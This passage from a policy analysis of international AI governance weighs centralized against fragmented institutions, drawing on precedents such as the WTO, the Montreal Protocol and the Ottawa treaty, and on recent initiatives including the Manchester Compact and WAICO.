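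Cihon and colleagues also worry that the public collapse of a prominent AI institution could discredit better proposals for years. An institution that survived without achieving anything could be worse, because governments could cite it as a reason to reject alternatives, much as opponents of the Kigali Amendment argued that HFCs already belonged to the climate regime.

### Can design keep an institution flexible?

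Cihon and colleagues say that an institution's brittleness depends far more on the details of its design than on centralization itself. They list periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, rules based on principles, and sunset clauses, and say such approaches have often worked. They do not examine individual cases, and the results in those cases are mixed.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless members renew it. The Uruguay Round's agreement on textiles worked this way. It gave rich countries ten years to dismantle their import quotas, then expired on 1 January 2005 along with whatever quotas remained. The WTO's ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions was also temporary, but members kept renewing it from 1998 onward. It has now lapsed, and a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting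 Concludes Without Decisions*. Both rules ended by default, but the textile negotiators had wanted theirs to. For AI, a sunset clause on a safety rule would favor whichever government wanted the rule gone, since it would only have to block renewal.

Scheduled renegotiation has a similar weakness, because a date can force governments to meet but can't make them agree. The Uruguay Round agreements set dates for more than 30 pieces of further work. Members quickly finished talks on basic telecommunications and financial services. They also reopened agriculture and services on schedule in 2000, but then folded them into the Doha Round, which was still going more than ten years after its launch, according to Moser and Rose.

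The Montreal Protocol does better because it also makes agreement easier. Its members must review their controls at least every four years. If they cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which is one reason HFCs were much harder to deal with. An AI body could copy this by letting members vote on technical thresholds while requiring unanimity for new subjects.

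Modular expansion means starting with a general agreement and adding more specific ones later. The ozone regime grew this way, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers the prospects for a framework convention on AI. New agreements are easy to add only if those who stay out cannot veto them, and the WTO's experience shows how the process can otherwise stall. In the 1990s, some WTO members quickly agreed to free trade in information technology products by changing their own tariff commitments, which required nobody else's approval. A recent e-commerce agreement has 67 members, but the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned its status within the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

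Rules based on principles set a general duty and leave the details open. The ILO adopted some in 1998, though Cihon and colleagues use the ILO in the 1990s as an example of rigidity. Its declaration on fundamental rights at work commits all members to principles such as the abolition of child labor, whether or not they have ratified the relevant treaties, and in 2022 the ILO added safe and healthy working conditions. The OECD also revised its AI principles in May 2024 to address generative AI. Neither text carries penalties, though. When broad rules are binding, somebody has to decide what they mean, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body over that power.

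Maas calls rules that can withstand or adapt to future technology "innovation-proof" governance. Maas's *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019) distinguishes two ways new military AI can disrupt existing law. In direct disruption, a new capability fits none of the law's categories. In indirect disruption, it changes which risks matter most or what governments want. Maas warned that talks focused on keeping humans in control of lethal autonomous weapons could miss other military uses of AI.

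That warning has held up well. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent problem is now the spread of modern AI across many more military operations, rather than autonomy itself. It cites reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the war with Iran. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes defining AI weapons by their behavior, which should help with direct disruption because such a definition can cover systems that nobody has built yet. Indirect disruption is harder to plan for. Negotiators can write a clause that makes rules easy to update, but if a powerful government decides that a new capability makes it better off without rules, it can use the same clause to weaken them.

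## Can one institution have both the major powers and strict rules?

Governments join treaties voluntarily, so a government that dislikes the rules can stay out. Negotiators therefore usually have to soften the rules to attract more members. Cihon and colleagues call this trade-off the dilemma of breadth versus depth.

Every multilateral agreement faces a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, but it is hardest for a central body, because the case for having one depends on getting both. A specialized treaty with 20 members can be useful while other treaties cover other countries. A "central" body with 20 members is one more fragment, while one with 190 members and no real rules can resolve few disputes or problems. Bundling issues together makes this harder, because a government that would accept rules on testing but not on autonomous weapons can sign one treaty and skip another,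 but must accept or reject a single package as a whole. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central body will have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

The WTO and the Montreal Protocol fit this prediction poorly, since both combined near-universal membership with binding rules. In both cases, the trade rules made staying out expensive. Bundling issues even helped in the Uruguay Round, where many developing countries accepted intellectual property rules they disliked, partly to get better access for their textiles and farm goods. So the trade-off is real, but its strength depends on what a reluctant government gains by joining.

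### Two climate agreements

The 2015 Paris Agreement gave up binding emission targets so that the United States would join. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and in 1997 senators had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set binding limits for rich countries alone. Negotiators in Paris therefore chose what Cihon and colleagues call "pledge and review". Each country sets its own target and must report its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. This let President Obama join without asking the Senate. After the American delegation objected on the last day, negotiators also changed "shall" to "should" in a clause on rich countries' emission targets.

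The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement's rules had been softened to accommodate the United States, and they stayed soft for the other members after it left.

Cihon and colleagues present this as a concession made to include the United States, but China and India had also resisted internationally binding targets for themselves, so an agreement without the United States would not necessarily have been strict. The Kyoto Protocol's binding targets applied only to rich countries, and the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew in 2012.

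In 2006, the United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea launched a smaller alternative to the UN climate talks, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Canada joined later. The members produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and they worked together on cleaner technology in industries such as steel, cement and power. Cihon and colleagues cite a claim that the partnership helped climate governance by getting around the deadlock in the UN talks and winning commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind.

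But those commitments were voluntary, and the partnership ended in 2011. It supports the claim that governments will join a small club when they won't join a comprehensive treaty, but not the stronger claim that the club will adopt strict rules. Members who dislike strict rules will block them there too.

### The critical-mass answer

A critical-mass agreement starts with the few parties whose participation matters most and lets others join later. For example, the governments that negotiated the WTO's 1996 agreement on information technology products agreed to cut their tariffs only once participants covered about 90% of world trade in those products. Countries outside the agreement got the lower tariffs without cutting their own, but they accounted for so little trade that the participants accepted this.

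Cihon and colleagues think this approach "may be able to deliver the best of both worlds". Their example, taken from earlier work on military AI, would split one comprehensive agreement into separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, on liability, and on limits to their use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. This reduces the number of subjects in each treaty, whereas the technology agreement reduced the number of countries that had to agree. Splitting by subject helps when a major power objects to one part of a package, but not when it objects to all binding rules.

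A small group with strict rules can reduce danger more than a large group with weak rules if its members hold most of the advanced computing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the danger from AI is proportional to the amount of advanced computing that developers use without safeguards. A treaty with 190 members covers all of this computing, but its weak rules reduce the danger by only 10%. A second treaty has ten members that hold 90% of the computing, and its strict rules reduce the danger from that share by 60%. The second treaty therefore reduces the total danger by 54% (90% × 60%).

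| Invented case | Computing covered | Reduction where rules apply | Overall reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190 states, weak rules | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten states, strict rules | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Ten states, strict rules, but all 190 states hold equal shares | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Strict rules, but a state with 40% stays out | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| That state stays out and half of the remaining computing moves there | 25% | 60% | 15% |
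| That state stays out and the members relax their rules to keep up | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

The small treaty achieves much more than the broad one because the industry is concentrated in a few countries. If every country had an equal share of the computing, ten strict members would achieve less than 190 lax ones. With these numbers, the small treaty does better as long as it covers more than about 17% of the computing, so it would still do better if a leading state left and a good deal of computing moved to non-members. But if members see a rival getting ahead, they may loosen their own rules, and then the broad treaty does better.

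The assumption of proportional danger also favors the small treaty. It is reasonable for harms that add up, such as fraud or discrimination. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty covering half of the world's computing might reduce the danger very little, because developers outside the treaty could still build such a system. The weak treaty would not prevent the catastrophe either, but the leading state would at least be a member when others tried to strengthen the rules.

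The real industry is more concentrated than the example. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes advanced AI development as the work of a few companies in the United States and China. A critical mass is therefore small, perhaps only two countries, but each of the two has something close to a veto. They have at least set up the China-US AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry welcomed it in September 2026 while insisting that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). A few days later, Donald Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

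### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

The hardest argument was about private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them. American negotiators, with support from several other delegations, wanted it to cover only public authorities unless a country chose to go further. The compromise treats the two differently:

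- Governments must apply the treaty's obligations to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf.
- For all other companies, each government must "address" the risks, but can choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare which it has chosen.

A country could therefore join and argue that its existing consumer or discrimination law meets the treaty's requirements for companies. Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defense. Members review one another's reports, but no court enforces the rules and there is no penalty for breaking them.

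The softer terms did attract signatures from the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU on the first day, 5 September 2024, and from Canada and Japan in February 2025. But only ratification binds a country to the treaty's obligations. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Although that is a low threshold, none of the more than a dozen signatories had ratified the convention as of June 2025, so it was not in force.

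The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration's hostility to AI rules makes American ratification unlikely. As with the Paris Agreement, negotiators may have made a lasting concession to win a temporary partner. The convention is still deeper than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because its duties on public authorities cover how they use AI, for instance in courts, policing and welfare offices. Governments were willing to accept strict rules for themselves, but the convention's rules for the most powerful developers are loose.

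### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, for 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

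- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checking is potentially the strictest of these guardrails. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", but the government's written list omits this. Almost any government could endorse the other guardrails, which are goals, and how strict they are depends on details that don't yet exist. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish proposed standards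 before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Leaders are then due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

Burnham's compact is so far a British proposal that no other country has to follow (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs support from the United States and China. Both governments had made their general positions clear before Burnham named the compact, and neither position suits it well.

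The American position is the harder obstacle. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. According to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, the US takes this position because a country that hosts most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than a country that hosts none. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition alone can keep a commitment out of its texts.

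China's government is more supportive of regulation but wants the rules written mainly through the UN. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and for a global framework based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). In November, after Britain's cyber security agency had described China as a major cyber threat, another spokesperson said that such claims would damage British credibility on AI safety (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). China's preference for the UN prioritizes broad participation. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits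 reveals a widening US-China divide*), but it is a place for discussion.

The United States and China have shown that they can agree in the G20 when the text commits them to little. In early September every member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports on the resulting Carolina Principles. Britain therefore has to ask the G20 for independent checks on developers barely a year after the group endorsed the case against new regulators. Such checks don't strictly require new regulators, because existing agencies or private auditors could do them, but they would still be a large shift for a body that needs every member's consent.

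### Going ahead without the leaders

If the G20 won't agree, Britain could form a "coalition of the willing" that would begin with technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico. The likely members are middle powers, meaning countries with large economies or diplomatic weight but few leading AI developers.

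Some governments are already organizing. Canada's AI minister convened like-minded ministers on 18 September 2026, and three days later its prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. In October, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership, under which they plan to share information on risks, coordinate tests of models and develop compatible standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These steps are practical, but none binds a developer. Britain had held back from what appears to be the same call, a Finland-led declaration supporting human control and mandatory measures before a model's release (Wingate, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, 2026).

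A middle-power coalition would look like the worst rows of the invented example, except that both leading states would be outside it instead of one. Its members would have to influence developers by means other than jurisdiction. They could make access to their markets conditional on independent testing, or restrict trade with countries that fail an international certification. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* made a version of this argument in December 2025, saying that standards agreed by the rest of the world would shape markets and that the United States risked being left out. Nine months later, the rest of the G20 had signed up to the American framework.

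Middle powers can use market access as leverage over the companies they would regulate, but they also depend on those companies. The American government reportedly planned to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to duplicative initiatives, a plan China's foreign ministry criticized as camp-based confrontation (People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). If Washington treated a British-led coalition as duplicative, a country could lose more by joining it than by staying out.

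Britain might get some stricter commitments directly from the companies. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before announcing the compact, and has offered the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations. A company can agree to such evaluations even if its government won't sign anything, but it can also set limits. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

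### Do shallow agreements deepen?

A weak compact might still be worth having if governments later strengthened it. The ozone treaties are the best precedent. The 1985 convention mostly committed countries to research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare, 2024) proposes that countries also start with a framework convention for AI.

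International statements on AI have mostly become longer without becoming stricter. The G20 adopted non-binding principles in 2019, drawn from the OECD's. According to Bennett School (2025), Saudi Arabia's presidency reaffirmed the commitments in 2020, and Italy's added labor rights, privacy and the environment in 2021. In a 2020 policy brief, the Global Solutions Initiative proposed a permanent G20 committee to coordinate AI governance, and suggested starting with a voluntary forum if governments were reluctant to commit. By 2026, G20 members were endorsing principles that opposed new regulators.

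Britain's own summit in 2023 followed a similar path. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called getting the United States, China, the EU, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign one commitment a major diplomatic achievement. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration. The 2023 effort didn't lead to binding rules, but it left behind the institute that is now drafting the compact's standards, and so added to what governments know about AI.

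The ozone rules had several advantages that AI governance lacks. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the evidence against CFCs quickly grew stronger. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham warned that AI could outrun human control, but called this "highly uncertain". Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing comparable to sell. The ozone treaty also had regular reviews and trade penalties for countries that didn't join. The Paris Agreement has regular reviews, with new pledges due every five years, but no penalty for staying out, and the G20 principles have neither reviews nor penalties.

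A serious accident could supply the missing evidence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* recommends that governments prepare for one by drafting modular treaties and agreeing in advance on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Middle powers could realistically do this work because it needs little money and no American or Chinese consent. But a crisis could also push governments toward secrecy and faster military development, particularly if they blamed each other for it. A fixed review date and agreed access for independent experts would do more than additional signatories to make the compact easier to strengthen later.

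## Does freedom to choose among forums help or harm?

If Britain gave up on the G20 and wrote AI standards with a smaller group, it would be forum shopping. Fragmentation makes this easier, because a government that dislikes one forum has others to turn to. Cihon and colleagues list four forms:

- *Moving an issue* means taking it from one body to another that is likely to treat it more favorably.
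- *Abandoning a body* means leaving it or no longer taking part. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, complaining that it was politicized and badly run.
- *Creating a new body* means founding an institution because the existing ones won't do what the founders want.
- *Setting bodies against each other* means working in several at once so that they compete, for instance by backing whichever offers better terms.

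Cihon and colleagues note that some governments use forum shopping to placate people at home, moving an issue to a forum that has no power to act on it.

### Why strong states usually do better

A threat to leave a negotiation works only if the remaining members need the country that makes it. A small country that walks out loses its vote, and the others carry on. If the United States left, the others would lose the chance to bind the largest economy, so they may change the text to keep it or follow it to another forum. Powerful governments can also afford to staff several forums at once. Cihon and colleagues report that the United States led most of the successful moves from one forum to another.

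They expect this advantage to carry over to AI, and compare the great powers' position to monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. Institutions that want to govern AI need the few countries that have most of the computing power and expertise, and those countries can choose among institutions. Companies can be selective too. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI, but seemed to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum lower priority.

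### Intellectual property

The standard example is the long dispute over patents and copyright. In the 1970s, developing countries used the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a large majority, to press for easier access to patented technology. Rich countries answered that the subject belonged to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the specialist agency, but developing countries also had a majority there. Talks in the early 1980s on revising the main patent treaty deadlocked because developing countries wanted looser rules and rich countries wanted stricter ones. WIPO's treaties also had no effective enforcement.

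The United States, with support from Europe and Japan, then took the subject to trade negotiators. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a move to the WTO, but the talks took place in the Uruguay Round, before the WTO existed. Brazil and India led the opposition, arguing that intellectual property belonged at WIPO. Rich countries had used the same argument against UNCTAD.

They lost because trade talks gave the United States more leverage. The United States could offer better access to its markets, and in 1988 it put punitive tariffs on Brazilian products because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. The final 1994 agreement required patents to last at least 20 years and allowed trade retaliation against countries that broke the rules. Countries had to accept the agreement to join the WTO. The United States and the European Community also withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country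 that stayed out of the WTO could not rely on its earlier trading rights with them.

Developing countries and campaigners responded by forum shopping too. They raised intellectual property in bodies that dealt with health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer called this "regime shifting" in a 2004 article that Cihon and colleagues cite. None of these bodies could rewrite the trade agreement, but the pressure contributed to a 2001 WTO declaration affirming that governments may license production of a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. This was a real gain, though much smaller than what rich countries had won in 1994. Meanwhile, the United States sought even stricter patent rules in bilateral trade deals.

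### The Ottawa landmine treaty

Weaker players did much better with landmines. Governments first negotiated limits on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they tightened its rules on antipersonnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa a year later and sign one. Campaigners helped recruit governments, and negotiators finished the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

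More than 160 countries have joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The United States supplied antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. The ban achieved a great deal in peacetime without the major military powers, but some members left when a neighbor outside the treaty became more threatening.

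The Ottawa treaty also left the older, weaker CCW protocol on mines in force, and all five of those major non-members belong to it.

### When a second forum lowers or raises the rule

An invented example shows why leaving a forum can have opposite effects. In it, a rule on AI can have any strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). We can compare outcomes by the average strictness that countries face, weighted by each country's share of the AI activity in question.

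In the first version, all countries are about to settle on a rule of 6 in one forum. A rival forum then opens with a rule of 3 and offers its members the same benefits. A country with half of the activity threatens to move there unless the main forum lowers its rule to 4. The average falls whether or not the others give in.

In the second version, the forum works by consensus, and one country vetoes anything above 2. The others want 8, so they create a new forum without a veto and adopt 8 there. The old rule lapses, so the country that stays behind has no rule to follow.

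| Invented case | Calculation | Average strictness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One forum, no rival | 6 for everyone | 6 |
| A rival opens and the main forum gives in | 4 for everyone | 4 |
| A rival opens, the main forum refuses and half of the activity leaves | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 | 4.5 |
| Consensus forum with a veto | 2 for everyone | 2 |
| New forum without the vetoing country, which has 20% of the activity | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.4 |
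| The same, but the vetoing country has 80% | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 | 1.6 |
| The same, but the old rule still binds the vetoing country | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 | 3.2 |

A rival forum weakens a rule when an important country wants a looser one and can get the benefits of cooperation elsewhere. The main forum can prevent this if it offers something the rival can't match, as the WTO did with access to markets.

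A new forum raises the average when the countries that leave want a stricter rule and account for enough of the activity, which with these numbers means more than 25%. If the old rule stays in force for the country left behind, as happened with landmines, any share is enough.

Stricter rules are not necessarily better. Moving intellectual property into trade talks escaped a deadlock and produced much stricter rules, so it was a success by the standard used in this example. Drug companies would agree, but a government that had to pay more for medicines might not.

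### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, the CCW's members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. By 2020, according to Cihon and colleagues, frustrated activists were already threatening to repeat the Ottawa strategy. Cihon and colleagues thought this might speed things up but also risked more forum shopping and weak or unimplemented agreements.

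Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far only partly moved their efforts to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and held consultations in New York in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Such resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly can also adopt a treaty and open it for signature. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade in 2013, the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. But it could not make the big exporters join. Russia never signed the treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

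The CCW talks continued in parallel. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, a first step toward possible treaty talks (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). A review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

The conference began badly. Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal meetings, as Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes as a supporter of a treaty and describes how the text then shrank:

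1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all of its operative parts in brackets, which mark words still in dispute. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
2. By Friday afternoon, the protocol had become a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the result would be binding.
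4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had become "elaborate" and the second had disappeared.

The CCW's expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

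The Swiss are right that the experts must now draft something within two years, but any member can still veto the draft. The new timetable also gives hesitant governments a reason to stay for now. Rauf expects the decision on leaving to depend on whether the work in 2027 and 2028 produces anything meaningful, and on whether the majority is willing to go elsewhere if it doesn't. A move elsewhere would follow the model of the "Oslo Process", in which governments left the deadlocked CCW and agreed in 2008 to ban cluster munitions.

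Leaving the current forum to negotiate a separate treaty would probably not lower anyone's obligations, because the countries that want to move are seeking a stricter rule and existing humanitarian law would continue to bind the others. It is less clear how much the treaty would add, since the United States and Russia, both major arms producers, would be outside it. But many other armies already use drones, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. If so, a ban among the countries likely to buy them could slow their spread even if the countries that make them did not join.

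Landmines were easier to regulate in one respect, because an inspector can count mines in a warehouse, whereas a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets. Treaty members would struggle to verify each other's compliance and could not control a hostile neighbor's. Still, more than a decade of consensus talks hasn't bound the United States or Russia either, so supporters of a treaty would give up little by leaving those talks.

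### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further and created a new organization. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. By mid-August the number had reached 38, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

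SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members of WAICO, none of them in the G7 or the European Union. South Korea and India are also absent. India's absence is the most surprising, because Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its longtime partners in the BRICS group, all signed. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolating itself.

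WAICO's stated powers are modest. The agreement, which international law professor Magliveras (2026) reviews article by article, covers only civilian AI. The organization is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of these functions includes inspecting developers or punishing members.

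The organization can avoid the kind of veto that paralyzed the weapons talks. Its governing council seeks consensus but can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, with one vote per member. At least two thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, that means at least 20, and if exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, 14 votes are enough (Magliveras gives 13, but two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14). The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organization could start work with very few members.

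On paper, the other members can outvote China. Sytnik (2026), a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, doubts in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that formal equality matters much when a minority of states controls the models, computing power, data and standards. Sytnik asks whether WAICO will turn the developing countries' numbers into technological strength or widen China's influence. SESEC raises a similar question about Chinese-led standards, since most members have limited technical capabilities.

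Observers also disagree about whether WAICO complements the UN or competes with it. China presents it as support for the UN. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the developing world, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described it as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Guterres attended the signing, although a secretary-general has reasons to be polite to one of the UN's most powerful members. The agreement commits WAICO to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

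China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, instead describes a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". Both descriptions can be true, because WAICO is legally independent of the UN but its members can agree on positions within it and then argue for them at the UN. Magliveras thinks the UN's current panel and dialogue on AI cannot produce binding rules, and that UN negotiators would find it hard to ignore WAICO if it managed to write some. WAICO would then look much more like a competitor to the UN. Governments also disagree about the UN's own role. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and European objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after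 divided vote* (2026)).

WAICO has no rules of its own, so it cannot yet weaken anyone's safety rules as the rival forum does in the invented example. It could do so later if its members adopted looser technical standards and treated compliance with them as sufficient. For now, the competition is mostly for members. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. This is a small inducement, since it averages fewer than ten places a year for each of more than a hundred countries.

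The American plan to keep partners out of "duplicative initiatives" would restrict other countries' forum shopping. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries concerned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but the draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it as of mid-August. Countries that work with both powers can compare what each offers in training, computing power or market access. If they had to choose, they would lose that leverage, and the two groups would share fewer members who could object when the groups' rules diverged.

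## Do separate AI bodies coordinate themselves?

Countries that belong to both an American and a Chinese group can object when the groups' rules diverge, but occasional objections will not keep rules compatible across dozens of institutions. Cihon and colleagues call this wider task policy coordination. They take no side on whether it favors centralization, because a central body could do it and separate bodies might manage it among themselves.

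### With a center and without one

A single organization has no rival whose mandate conflicts with its own, and its staff can compare a proposed rule with existing ones before members adopt it. It also gives governments a place where each expects to find the others when a new problem comes up. These advantages matter for AI because some decisions affect many fields at once. A limit on computing power, for example, would affect medical research, policing and weapons, which now fall to different institutions.

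The opposing argument draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom favored polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making bodies adjust to and learn from one another. In a 2010 article on climate change, she argued that cities, regions and countries could act without waiting for a global treaty, and that trying different policies would show which ones worked. Some of her evidence came from American police departments, where her team found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods.

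That evidence is only partly relevant to AI. Researchers could compare the police departments because the departments did similar work in similar places. The departments also shared courts that could settle disputes. Countries regulate AI under very different conditions and share no such court.

Separate institutions can also coordinate by asking one another for help. Cihon and colleagues note that several organizations have tried to cut greenhouse gases within their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. But the conference can make such requests only when its members agree, and in 2013 they could not agree even to urge action on HFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

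Fariborz Zelli and Harro van Asselt, who study environmental institutions, describe supporters of polycentric governance as trusting the invisible hand of a market of institutions. Cihon and colleagues doubt that such a market would work for AI, because great powers have an advantage in forum shopping. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to Brookings.

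### What the WTO's history shows

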